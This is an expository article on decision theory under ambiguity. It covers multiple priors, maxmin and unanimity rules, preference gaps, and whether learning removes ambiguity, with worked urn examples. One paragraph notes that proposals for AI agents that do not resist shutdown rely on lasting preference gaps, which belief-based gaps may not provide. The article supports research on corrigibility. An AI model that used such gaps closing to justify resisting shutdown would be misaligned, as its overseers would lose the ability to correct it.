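# When ambiguity survives learning: signals of uncertain quality and lasting gaps in preference

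## What is ambiguity, and what is a preference gap that comes from beliefs?

In decision theory, an agent faces ambiguity when its information does not single out one probability for each event that matters to it. Under risk, the agent has one definite probability for each event. A bet on a fair coin involves only risk. A bet on whether a new company will still exist in ten years usually also involves ambiguity, because a careful person may find that a probability of one third fits the evidence about as well as two thirds.

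Ambiguity can make an agent cautious, and it can also leave the agent without a preference. Suppose an agent prefers option A to option B only when A is better under every probability it takes seriously. For some pairs, neither option will pass that test, yet the agent does not regard the two as exactly equal in value. Such a pair is a preference gap. The gap is belief-based if it exists because the agent has several probabilities. New evidence changes those probabilities and may close the gap, so how long it can last depends on how the agent learns as well as on its preferences.

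### Two urns

The standard illustration of ambiguity comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The version here follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. The subject knows that urn A holds 50 of each colour, but learns nothing more about urn B. Someone will draw one ball at random from each urn, and the subject ranks four bets that pay $100: black from A, red from A, black from B and red from B. The typical subject is indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefers either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

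No single probability for urn B can produce this ranking. If a subject goes by probabilities and prefers black from A to black from B, she must think black from B is less likely than one half. By the same reasoning, she must think red from B is less likely than one half. But the two probabilities must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below one half. Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, although the choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule.

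One explanation, from Gilboa and Schmeidler, is that the subject knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior (a probability distribution held before seeing any data), so she uses a set of priors. For urn B, the set might contain every probability of black from 0.3 to 0.7. Her preference then depends on how she uses the set to choose, and there are two well-known ways to do this.

### Maxmin and unanimity

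The maxmin rule values each option by its expected utility under the worst prior in the set:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p\,u(f)$$

Here *f* is the option, *C* is the set of priors, *u* is a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and the expectation is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities in *p*. For simplicity, utility is in dollars. A bet on black from urn B is worth $30, because the worst prior for that bet gives black a probability of 0.3. A bet on red is also worth $30, because its worst prior gives black 0.7 and red 0.3. Both bets on urn A are worth $50. These values match the pattern in Ellsberg's example.

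The maxmin rule gives every option a single number, so the agent can rank any two options or treat them as equal, however wide its set of priors. Decision theorists call this property completeness, and Gilboa and Schmeidler include it among their axioms. They weaken a different axiom, independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the agent mixes each of them with a third. Urn B shows why a cautious agent might violate it. If a fair coin decides whether the subject bets on black or on red, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth 50, although each bet alone is worth only 30. Full independence would not allow such a hedge, in which two equally good bets combine into a better one.

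The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), a paper he first circulated in 1986, gives up the other axiom. He keeps independence and drops completeness. The title refers to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated uncertainty with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. Bewley proves that an agent who satisfies the remaining standard axioms behaves as if it had a set of priors and followed the unanimity rule:

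$$f \succ g \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_p\,u(f) > \mathbb{E}_p\,u(g)\ \text{ for every } p\in C$$

The symbol ≻ means "the agent prefers". Under this rule, the agent prefers neither bet on black, because black from urn A is worth 50, while black from urn B is worth anything from 30 to 70 depending on the prior. Bewley accepts that his theory therefore does not determine Ellsberg's choices, so the experiments neither confirm nor contradict it. He counts this as a point in favour of maxmin.

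Maxmin and unanimity never conflict when they use the same set of priors. If every prior favours *f* over *g*, then *f*'s worst case is better than *g*'s, so a maxmin agent also prefers *f*. The rules differ only on the remaining pairs, which maxmin ranks by their worst cases and unanimity leaves unranked. Ambiguity therefore produces a gap only if the agent requires its priors to agree before it ranks two options. Bewley notes that unanimity preferences are complete if and only if the set of priors has a single member. An agent with one utility function will therefore lose its gaps if its ambiguity disappears, so a lasting belief-based gap requires lasting ambiguity.

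### A ticket, a sure sum and a sweetening

A ticket pays 1 if the next ball drawn from an urn is black and nothing otherwise. Under the agent's priors, the probability of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. This range, from the lowest to the highest probability the agent gives to the next event, is its predictive interval. Utility is again equal to money, so the ticket's expected utility is the probability of black.

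A unanimity agent prefers the ticket to any sure sum below 0.4, because the ticket is worth more than that under every prior. It prefers any sure sum above 0.8 to the ticket. It cannot rank the ticket against sure sums from 0.4 to 0.8, inclusive. Bewley interprets the ends of such an interval as prices, so the agent would buy the ticket for a little less than 0.4 and sell it for a little more than 0.8. A maxmin agent with the same priors values the ticket at 0.4, so it prefers a sure 0.6 to the ticket.

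The unanimity agent does not rank the ticket against 0.6 for sure, and adding 0.1 to either option leaves them unranked. If the 0.1 is added to the ticket, its expected utility runs from 0.5 to 0.9, still partly below 0.6 and partly above. If it is added to the sure sum instead, 0.7 still lies inside the ticket's interval from 0.4 to 0.8. A small improvement to one of two unranked options is called a sweetening, and it distinguishes a preference gap from indifference. If the agent had been indifferent between the ticket and 0.6, any improvement to either, even 0.01, would have made it prefer the improved option.

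A large enough sweetening closes a preference gap. In this example, either the ticket or the sure sum can gain up to 0.2 before the agent prefers it. These two amounts always add up to the width of the predictive interval, so it matters how much ambiguity survives learning, as well as whether any does. An agent that has narrowed its interval to between 0.58 and 0.62 still has a gap at 0.6, but a sweetening of 0.1 closes it.

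A preference gap also doesn't determine what the agent will do when it has to choose. Bewley points out that choices alone do not distinguish indifference from a gap, since a person who has picked one option will either accept or refuse a small bribe to switch. He adds an assumption called inertia, under which the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers the alternative. Inertia makes the gap visible in the agent's choices. An agent that holds the ticket refuses to sell it for 0.7, but if the same agent had started with 0.6 in cash, it would refuse to exchange the cash for the ticket plus 0.1. Bewley says that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it.

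Designers of AI agents care about this because some proposals for agents that do not resist shutdown rely on preference gaps that persist under sweetening, a slight improvement to one option. An agent with no preference between continuing to run and shutting down has no evident reason to give anything up for either. If the gaps come from the agent's beliefs, they may close as the agent learns.

### Gaps that come from tastes

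An agent can have preference gaps without ambiguity. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent wins a painting, and the agent has not decided how much the painting matters compared with money. Under one of its utility functions the painting is worth 0.8, and under another 1.6. The chance of winning is one half, so the bet is worth 0.4 or 0.8. If the agent prefers one option to another only when all its utility functions agree, it does not rank the bet against 0.6 for sure. Sweetening one option by 0.1 still does not make the agent prefer it, just as with the ticket. This is a taste-based gap, since the agent knows all the probabilities but has several utility functions.

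The formal basis is a theorem by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. If incomplete preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility, they correspond to a set of utility functions. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, present the two models together as indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs. An agent can have both, and Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for the combined case, with several priors and several utility functions.

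The agent's choices about the ticket and the painting look alike, with the same interval and the same reaction to a sweetening. They differ in what could close the gap. Watching more balls come out of the urn may narrow the range of probabilities for black. Watching the coin a thousand times won't close the gap for the painting, because the agent already has the right probability and wasn't hesitating over the coin. Data can't confirm or refute a utility function, because it makes no predictions. Evidence can still affect tastes indirectly. If the agent is really unsure how much it would enjoy the painting once it hung on the wall, its doubt concerns a fact, and the gap was belief-based to begin with.

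### What one draw does to a set of priors

An agent with a single prior learns by using Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The likelihood is the probability of the observed signal given the hypothesis, and it determines how the agent interprets the signal.

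Suppose that the urn behind the ticket contains ten balls, of which either nine are black or three are, the rest being red. The draws are random, and each ball goes back into the urn. A black ball has likelihood 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second, so it triples the odds in favour of nine:

$$\frac{P(\text{nine}\mid\text{black})}{P(\text{three}\mid\text{black})}=\frac{0.9}{0.3}\times\frac{P(\text{nine})}{P(\text{three})}$$

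A red ball has likelihoods 0.1 and 0.7 and divides the same odds by seven.

The agent has a set of priors for "nine", containing every value from 1/6 to 5/6. At these two extremes, the probability that the next ball is black is 0.4 and 0.8, as in the example above. Prior-by-prior updating, which many authors call full Bayesian updating, applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps them all. We only need to follow the two extremes, because every other prior stays between them.

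| Draws so far | Lowest probability of black next | Highest probability of black next | Ticket or 0.6 for sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 | Unranked |
| One black | 0.53 | 0.86 | Unranked |
| Two black | 0.69 | 0.89 | Prefers the ticket |
| One red | 0.32 | 0.55 | Prefers 0.6 |
| One red, one black | 0.35 | 0.71 | Unranked |

Two black draws close the gap, but the agent still has many priors, so it would still not rank the pair if the sure amount were 0.75 instead of 0.6. A closed gap can reopen. After one red ball the agent prefers the sure 0.6, but if the next ball is black, it no longer has a preference.

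In Bewley's theory, this way of updating follows from the axioms. He assumes that an agent who learns that an event has occurred compares options as it would earlier have compared bets that pay nothing unless the event occurs. The agent therefore then prefers one option to another exactly when every prior, conditioned on the event, favours the first. Other rules for updating a set of priors discard some of the priors and can lead to different long-run results.

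### The fixed unknown and the next draw

In the urn with nine or three black balls, the agent learns about something that stays the same, and whatever it learns carries over to the next draw. These two features need not occur together, as *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) shows with an urn of five balls, each black or white. A fair coin toss determines the colour of one ball, the "coin ball". The agent knows only that at least one of the other four is black and at least one is white.

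In one scenario, the agent sees a ball drawn from the urn and put back, and this repeats indefinitely. The urn's composition is unknown but never changes. Epstein and Schneider find it intuitive that the ambiguity should disappear in the long run, with the agent coming to treat the observed share of black balls as the true one.

In another scenario the coin ball stays, but before each draw a new administrator, who knows nothing of earlier urns or draws, replaces the other four balls as he likes, subject to the same minimum of one per colour. The agent may still learn the colour of the coin ball. Suppose it knows for certain that the ball is black. The next urn then holds two, three or four black balls out of five, and the agent has no basis for weighting these cases, so its predictive interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the same as for the original ticket. No number of past draws will shrink this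 interval, because the agent cannot learn from them what the next administrator will do.

"Ambiguity persists" can thus mean that the agent never learns a fixed fact, or that it never arrives at a single probability for the next observation. Epstein and Schneider show that in their model, under regularity conditions, the agent's beliefs about the fixed feature converge to one value, while ambiguity about the next draw need not vanish. The reverse is also possible. If an unchanging urn contains a sealed envelope whose contents have no influence on the draws, the agent may learn to predict the draws well while its ambiguity about the contents stays the same. Which kind of persistence matters depends on the bet. With the changing urns, the preference gap disappears for a bet on the coin ball once the agent knows its colour, but remains for a bet on the next draw.

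Even then, whether there is a preference gap depends on the agent's decision rule. Epstein and Schneider's agent uses a version of the maxmin rule. If the coin ball is known to be black, a maxmin agent offered the ticket or a sure 0.6 always takes the 0.6, whether after ten draws or ten million. A unanimity agent facing the same urns never ranks the two options.

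## When does more data make ambiguity disappear?

Learning is easiest when an urn's contents never change, and in that case the ambiguity disappears. Massimo Marinacci proved this in *Learning from ambiguous urns* (2002). Epstein and Schneider report that the paper shows ambiguity disappearing with repeated draws, with replacement, from one ambiguous urn, although it is sometimes cited as a reference for lasting ambiguity.

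Marinacci's agent considers finitely many compositions of the urn, including the true one. Under each composition, the draws are independent and have the same probabilities every time. There is a single likelihood, so the agent has no doubt about how to interpret a black ball. It has a set of priors over the compositions, and every prior gives the true one a positive probability. Because the set is compact, these probabilities cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. The agent updates each prior separately, and with probability one they all converge to certainty about the true composition.

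Marinacci measures the ambiguity of an option as the difference between its highest and lowest expected utility across the priors. For the ticket on black, this difference is the width of the predictive interval. His theorem implies that the width shrinks to zero.

### The ticket after a hundred draws

In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley published a model that makes it easy to compute how ambiguity shrinks with more data. He began with a closed bag of coloured marbles. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) repeats his two questions about it: what is the probability that the first marble drawn is red, and what is the probability that the next one is red after the sequence blue, green, blue, blue, green, red?

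With only two colours, this is the imprecise beta model. A beta distribution is a standard prior for an unknown proportion, and it works like a stock of imaginary earlier draws. Suppose the stock holds *s* draws, of which a share *t* were black. After *k* black balls in *n* real draws, the probability that the next ball is black is

$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

The model fixes *s*, usually at 2, and lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1. With *s* = 2, the predictive interval runs from *k*/(*n*+2) to (*k*+2)/(*n*+2). With no data, it runs from 0 to 1. In Walley's example, one of six marbles drawn from a bag was red, so the probability that the next is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8.

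Suppose that 60% of the balls drawn so far are black, and that a unanimity agent compares the ticket with a sure 0.6:

| Draws | Predictive interval | Gain at which the ticket catches up | Gain at which the sure sum catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.5988 to 0.6008 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |

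The agent prefers an option once it is improved by more than the listed amount. The width of the interval is 2/(*n*+2) whatever colours are drawn, so after 19 draws an improvement of 0.1 is enough to end any gap in preference between the ticket and a sure sum.

If the urn really is 60% black and the agent is offered a sure 0.6, the interval sometimes covers 0.6 and sometimes misses it, because the observed share fluctuates around that value. The interval covers 0.6 in about 16% of samples of 100 draws and in about 1.6% of samples of 10,000. The gap in preference keeps reopening, but less and less often, and each time a smaller sweetening closes it. Against any other sure sum, the agent eventually forms a preference and keeps it.

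### Why the priors come to agree

The urn with either nine or three black balls out of ten shows the argument. In odds, the agent's priors for nine run from 1:5 to 5:1. Suppose ten draws produce nine black balls, each of which triples the odds, and one red ball, which divides them by seven. Both odds go up by the same factor:

$$\frac{3^9}{7}\approx 2{,}812$$

The lower odds are now about 562 to 1 and the higher odds about 14,059 to 1. They still differ by a factor of 25, as they did at the start, and more draws won't change that. But the probability of nine is now above 0.998 under both priors, so the probability that the next ball is black lies between 0.8989 and 0.9000. The difference between the priors therefore makes almost no difference to bets on that ball.

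This example depends on each of Marinacci's assumptions. The two odds grow by the same factor because the priors share one likelihood; an agent with multiple likelihoods would have several factors for the same ball. The factors accumulate because every draw comes from the same urn. And each prior must give nine a positive probability, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever is drawn.

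David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a more general theorem forty years earlier, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose Anna and Ben watch the same data, and Ben gives a positive probability to every event that Anna does. Anna should then be certain that Ben's probabilities for the whole future will eventually come as close as she likes to her own. Without this condition, they may never converge. If Anna is sure that the urn holds nine black balls and Ben is sure that it holds three, no sequence of draws will make their probabilities converge.

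One can treat the priors in an agent's set like these people, with two caveats. Merging alone does not make the shared opinion true, since Anna's certainty is relative to her own probabilities. The theorem also compares only two opinions at a time, so in an infinite set, every pair of priors may eventually merge while at every moment some pairs are still far apart. Marinacci's compactness assumption rules this out.

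### Agreement on a wrong answer

Statisticians call a learning problem misspecified when the true composition isn't on the agent's list. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, show that ambiguity can fade even then. It fades if the data favour a single model, or several models with identical predictions, whether or not the agent learns the truth.

For a finite list of models, and a compact set of priors that each give every model a positive probability, one version of their condition uses only the observed sequence. Ambiguity fades if there is one model $\hat\theta$ such that, for every other model θ on the list,

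$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P_{\hat\theta}(x_1,\dots,x_t)}=0$$

For ambiguity to disappear, the likelihood of every rival must become negligible relative to that of $\hat\theta$. In another version of this condition, one model must have the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. This divergence measures how much worse a model predicts than the truth does, per observation, on a logarithmic scale.

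Their example is an urn that the agent believes holds three balls, either two white and one red or two red and one white. The agent has two priors, which give the mostly white urn probabilities of one half and three quarters. Each white draw doubles the odds of that urn, and each red draw halves them, so the draws affect the odds only through the number of white draws minus the number of red.

Suppose the draws actually come from an urn in which three out of five balls are white. After 60 white and 40 red draws, the odds for two white have risen by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. Both priors converge on a probability of 2/3 for white, although the right value is 3/5. The agent's preference gap has closed, but it now mistakenly prefers a ticket on white, worth 0.60, to a sure 0.63.

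The result changes if white and red are drawn equally often, because neither composition then fits the draws better. Marinacci and Massari first take the strictly alternating sequence white, red, white, red, and so on. After every even number of draws, however long the sequence runs, both priors return to their starting values, and the probability that the next ball is white is 1/2 under one and 7/12 under the other.

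They find that ambiguity also persists when the draws are random and each colour has a probability of one half. The difference between the numbers of white and red draws then behaves like the running score in a coin-tossing game, which returns to zero infinitely often. Each return restores the original disagreement. But after 10,000 draws, one colour is ahead by about 80 on average, and a lead of ten is enough to bring the two predictions within 0.001 of each other. The lead is ten or less in only about 9% of cases. Most of the time the agent is nearly certain of one wrong composition or the other, with short spells of ambiguity in between.

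Such exact ties are exceptional if the agent has finitely many models and every draw follows the same probabilities. Marinacci and Massari still hesitate to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. They point to stock returns, where data are plentiful but no test clearly favours one of the several competing models. They also prove only that their conditions are sufficient for ambiguity to fade, although their examples suggest that the conditions could not be weakened much.

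Ambiguity can also survive when some outcomes never occur. In another example from the paper, the agent expects three colours, *a*, *b* and *c*. One model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and the other gives 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. The two priors give the first model weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If only *a* ever comes up, both models predict every observation equally well, so the weights never change. The agent's probability of *b* still ranges from 0.2 to 0.3 after a million draws. A further theorem in the paper excludes this case by requiring that every outcome always have some chance of occurring.

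### When every proportion is a candidate

The equal-colours example depends on the agent's short list of candidates. If one half had been on the list, both priors would have moved towards it. Massari and Newton (2020) prove a general version of this result in *When does ambiguity fade away?*. They show that lasting ambiguity is possible with finitely many candidate models only if the problem is misspecified, and that it cannot occur with a naturally rich set of candidates, such as every proportion between 0 and 1.

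The theorem requires the models to form a standard statistical family, such as coin tosses or normal distributions. The set of priors must again be compact, and each prior must spread its weight continuously over all parameter values. For an ambiguous coin, the set could contain every beta prior whose two parameters lie between fixed positive limits. Ambiguity then fades on every sequence in which the share of heads stays away from 0 and 1.

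Massari and Newton assume nothing about how the data arise. Every prior ends up close to the parameter value that best fits the observations so far, even if that value never settles. In a sequence of one black ball, two red, four black, eight red and so on, the share of black balls swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Under Walley's model, the predictive interval after 1,023 draws runs from 0.333 to 0.335. After the next 1,024 balls, which are all black, it runs from 0.666 to 0.667.

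This agent has almost no ambiguity at either point, but its predictions are terrible. All its models treat the draws as independent with a constant probability, so none of its priors can represent the pattern. The theorem shows that ambiguity disappears for an agent committed to such models, but it gives no reason to commit to them.

### A lenient test of the priors

Ambiguity can last with one urn and one likelihood if the agent is lenient towards priors that fit badly. Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, model an agent that tests its priors against the data and updates only those that pass. A prior μ passes if

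$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\ln P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)\ \ge\ \gamma\,\max_{\mu'}\sum_\theta \mu'(\theta)\ln P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The sums average the log-likelihood over the compositions θ, weighted by each prior. These logarithms are negative, so a γ above 1 lowers the threshold. Zimper and Ma call γ the "stubbornness" parameter.

Suppose the urn is 60% black and the agent has nine priors, each putting all its weight on one share of black: 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. In the long run, the prior at 60% scores −0.673 per draw. The priors at 50% and 70% score −0.693 and −0.696, and the one at 40% scores −0.754. With γ at 1.05, the cutoff is −0.707, so the priors from 50% to 70% keep passing and the predictive interval stays at 0.5 to 0.7. With γ at 1.2, the interval stays at 0.4 to 0.8. With γ at 1, only the prior at 60% survives.

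This happens because the set includes priors that rule out the truth, contrary to Marinacci's assumption, and because the test doesn't become stricter as data accumulate. After 1,000 draws of which 600 are black, the likelihood of a 50% share is about two billionths of the likelihood of 60%. But the average scores per draw remain within 3% of each other, so the prior at 50% still passes despite the overwhelming evidence against it. Zimper and Ma intended the model to describe people, and built it to fit an experiment in which subjects kept violating a standard axiom of rational choice despite statistical learning.

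*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) takes almost the opposite view. Under its interpretation of multiple priors, an agent should not start out ignorant of the data-generating process if some conceivable experiment could distinguish between the agent's priors. If repeated sampling counts as such an experiment, a fixed urn would not justify a set of priors even before sampling begins, and only ambiguity that no data could remove would justify one.

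### Priors too stubborn to learn

Walley's model works because it limits the strength of the priors. If the agent admits every beta prior, however strong, it learns nothing about the ticket. If 60 of 100 real draws are black, a prior equivalent to 10,000 imaginary draws with one black ball gives a probability of 61/10,100, or 0.006, that the next ball is black. A prior equivalent to 9,999 black balls in 10,000 draws gives 0.996. Stronger priors give probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so after this or any other sample the predictive interval is still (0, 1), as it was before any draws.

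Philosophers call this belief inertia. With enough draws, the prediction from each prior in the set approaches the true share. But after any number of draws, the set still contains priors so strong that their predictions have hardly moved. Even after a million black balls in a row, a unanimity agent with this set cannot rank the ticket against any sure sum between 0 and 1, and a maxmin agent still values the ticket at 0.

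An agent might want such a large set to avoid believing more than its evidence supports. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the view that an agent's set should include every credence function (an assignment of degrees of belief) compatible with the evidence. On this view, an agent that has seen no draws must include the dogmatic priors, because it has no evidence against them. Vallinder argues that inertia affects far more than a few special cases and is hard to avoid without giving up the reason for using sets.

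The philosopher James Joyce, who defended sets of credences in a 2010 paper, accepts inertia in cases of complete ignorance. To learn from data, an agent needs some prior view of how the data bear on the question, and a completely ignorant agent has none. This fairly describes the agent that admits every beta prior, since it has no view on whether a hundred draws are a lot of evidence or hardly any.

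Walley supplies that view by fixing *s*. The width of the interval is then *s*/(*n*+*s*), so *s* draws halve its initial width. With 60 black balls in 100 draws, *s* = 2 gives an interval from 0.588 to 0.608, while *s* = 1,000 gives one from about 0.05 to 0.96. Vallinder's objection applies here, because nothing the agent has observed favours 2 over 1,000. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for the solution in requirements on the set as a whole. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it became aware of new possibilities before or after it received its evidence.

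Any particular value of *s* is hard to defend, but the interval will eventually shrink to a point under any finite bound on prior strength. The agent therefore only has to rule out priors of unlimited strength, which is a weak assumption but still one it brings to the data. If the bound is large, the ambiguity can last a long time. With a bound of one million, the interval is still 0.99 wide after 10,000 draws, so an agent that makes only 10,000 observations in its lifetime would keep nearly all the preference gaps it started with.

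## How can ambiguity outlast unlimited data?

An agent drawing from a fixed urn eventually loses its ambiguity if it knows how to interpret each draw and limits the strength of its priors. Epstein and Schneider study agents that do not know how to interpret a draw and have several likelihoods for the same signal, because something they do not understand also affects the signal and may change between draws. Such an agent can learn everything that stays the same and still have a range of probabilities for the next draw, however much data it collects.

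### Bets on three kinds of urn

Epstein and Schneider compare the two five-ball scenarios described earlier with a third. In the *fixed urn*, the four balls besides the coin ball never change, while in the *changing urns*, a new administrator replaces them before every draw. In both cases, the agent knows only that the four include at least one ball of each colour. In the third scenario, a *risky urn*, the agent knows that two of the four are black and two are white.

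The agent can bet that the next ball from one of these urns is black. Epstein and Schneider find it intuitive that the agent would prefer the risky urn to the other two before any draws, as in Ellsberg's example. The agent should be indifferent between the fixed urn and the first of the changing urns, because it has the same information about both. After one black draw from each, the fixed urn becomes more attractive than the next of the changing urns, because the black ball is better evidence about an urn that the agent will draw from again.

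In the long run, if the agent sees the same sample in all three scenarios, it should treat the risky urn and the fixed urn alike. It should still prefer either one to the changing urns, because it knows no more about the next administrator than it did about the first.

Epstein and Schneider did not test these thought experiments on subjects. But the experiments show that an agent with one prior and one likelihood would have no reason to avoid the changing urns. Such an agent would have to assign a probability to each choice the next administrator might make, which would give it a definite probability for the next draw.

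### Old signals and new ones

The model has four parts. A parameter θ represents whatever stays the same. The agent has a set of priors $M_0$ over the possible values of θ, and a set of likelihoods $L$, each of which gives the probability of every signal for every value of θ. A number α between 0 and 1 determines how readily the agent discards explanations that fit the data badly.

For the changing urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball. A fair coin decided this colour, so the agent has a single prior of one half for each colour. The ambiguity is in the likelihoods. If the agent expects λ of the other four balls to be black, the probability of a black draw is (λ+1)/5 with a black coin ball and λ/5 with a white one. The set $L$ contains a likelihood for every λ from 1 to 3. For the fixed urn, θ is the share of black balls in the whole urn. The ambiguity is in the priors, so the agent has several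 priors over θ but only one likelihood.

After *t* signals, the agent's probabilities for the next one form the set

$$\mathcal P_t=\Big\{\sum_\theta \ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\,\mu_t(\theta)\;:\;\mu_t\in M_t^{\alpha},\ \ell\in L\Big\}$$

Here $M_t^{\alpha}$ is the agent's current set of probability distributions over θ. The agent combines each of these with every likelihood in $L$.

To find $M_t^{\alpha}$, the agent considers different theories of how its data arose. A theory consists of a prior $\mu_0$ and one likelihood for each past signal, $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_t$. The likelihoods can differ from signal to signal, because the administrators may have filled their urns differently. The agent keeps a theory if it passes a likelihood-ratio test:

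$$\sum_\theta\mu_0(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_{\tilde\mu_0,\,\tilde\ell_1,\dots,\tilde\ell_t}\ \sum_\theta\tilde\mu_0(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{t}\tilde\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)$$

The left side is the probability of the observed signals $s_1,\dots,s_t$ under the theory. The right side is α times their highest probability under any theory. The agent applies Bayes' rule to each theory that passes. With α = 1, it keeps only the theories that fit best, which is maximum-likelihood updating. With α = 0, it would keep them all, which is prior-by-prior updating extended to theories. The agent repeats the test after every signal, so it may readmit a theory it had discarded.

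Zimper and Ma's lenient test compared average log-likelihoods and never became stricter. This test compares the probabilities of whole samples, so with a fixed α it becomes stricter as the sample grows. With α = 0.1, a theory's average likelihood per draw (the geometric mean) must be at least 79% of the best theory's after 10 draws, and at least 99.8% after 1,000.

The agent tests its theories about the past but keeps all of $L$ for the future. Suppose 30 of 50 draws from the changing urns are black. The agent can reasonably doubt that nearly all the past urns contained only one black ball besides the coin ball. But it learns nothing from this about the next administrator, who has never heard of the earlier ones and may well put in just one such black ball.

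The use of several likelihoods predates this model. Epstein and Schneider credit the statistician Peter Huber, who outlined a proposal in 1973, and Walley, whose 1991 book contains a statistical model in the same spirit. Epstein and Schneider's model adds a theory of choice over time, in which the agent's later choices are consistent with its earlier plans.

### From one draw to a hundred

A signal that the agent cannot interpret with confidence can create ambiguity where there was none. Before any draws, the coin ball is black with probability one half. Suppose the first draw is black. If the urn contains only one other black ball, the probability that the coin ball is black rises to 2/3. If it contains three others, the draw is weaker evidence and the probability rises only to 4/7. For the risky urn, the probability is exactly 3/5.

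In an earlier draft, Epstein and Schneider use this calculation to argue that people would rather bet on the coin ball in the risky urn, even though the two bets were equally good before the draw. A white draw also creates ambiguity, putting the probability of a black coin ball between 1/3 and 3/7. Statisticians call it dilation when the set of probabilities for an event widens whatever signal arrives. Dilation can open a preference gap for a unanimity agent. Before the draw, the agent prefers a sure 0.6 to a bet that pays 1 if the coin ball is black, but after a black draw it can no longer rank the two.

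The next table gives the probability that the next ball is black in each scenario, with α = 0.1.

| Draws so far | Risky urn | Fixed urn | Changing urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| One black | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| 60 black in 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

After one black draw, the lowest probability of black on the next draw is slightly lower for the changing urns than for the fixed urn. A pessimist about the changing urns can suppose that the first urn held three other black balls, which would make the draw weak evidence about the coin ball, and that the next urn will hold only one. A pessimist about the fixed urn cannot assume both, because there is only one urn. A maxmin agent therefore prefers to bet on the fixed urn, as Epstein and Schneider wanted.

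After a hundred draws, the interval for the fixed urn has shrunk almost to a point. The interval for the changing urns has moved up by 0.1 but is as wide as it was before the first draw.

Ambiguity about the coin ball doesn't always shrink steadily either. Epstein and Schneider follow an agent who uses a very lenient test (α = 0.001) and sees 60% black balls throughout. The agent's interval for the coin ball is wider after 20 draws than after five, because a longer sample allows more extreme interpretations. If each black ball drawn came from an urn with only one other black ball, six of them would make it very probable that the coin ball is black, while three would be weaker evidence. With still more data, the test rules out the extreme interpretations and the interval shrinks.

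### The theorem

Epstein and Schneider prove a general result about the long run. Let φ(*s*) be the long-run frequency of signal *s*, and define

$$H(\theta)=\max_{(\ell_s)}\ \sum_s\varphi(s)\,\log\ell_s(s\mid\theta)$$

For each kind of signal, the agent chooses the likelihood in $L$ that makes that signal most probable given θ. *H* then measures how well θ explains the data under these likelihoods.

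Theorem 1 applies when there are finitely many parameter values, α is positive, the frequency of each signal converges with probability one, and a single value θ\* maximises *H*. At least one prior must also give θ\* positive probability, and every prior that does must give it at least some fixed minimum. Then all the agent's surviving distributions over θ converge to certainty about θ\*, at a common rate. The agent's set of probabilities for the next signal converges to the whole set of likelihoods at θ\*, so ambiguity about that signal remains whenever those likelihoods differ.

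Suppose 60% of the balls from the changing urns are black in the long run. A black draw is most probable if three of the other balls are black, and a white draw is most probable if only one is. This gives

$$H(\text{black})=0.6\ln\tfrac45+0.4\ln\tfrac35\approx-0.338$$

$$H(\text{white})=0.6\ln\tfrac35+0.4\ln\tfrac45\approx-0.396$$

Black has the higher value, so the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black and ends up with the predictive interval of [0.4, 0.8] described earlier. By the same reasoning, the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black whenever more than half the draws are black, and that it is white whenever fewer than half are. The theorem does not apply if exactly half the draws are black.

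For the fixed urn, the predictive interval converges to 0.6. The test matters here too if the agent's set includes the prior that only one of the four other balls is black. That prior gives zero probability to an urn with three black balls out of five, so no amount of data could correct it, but the test eventually discards it.

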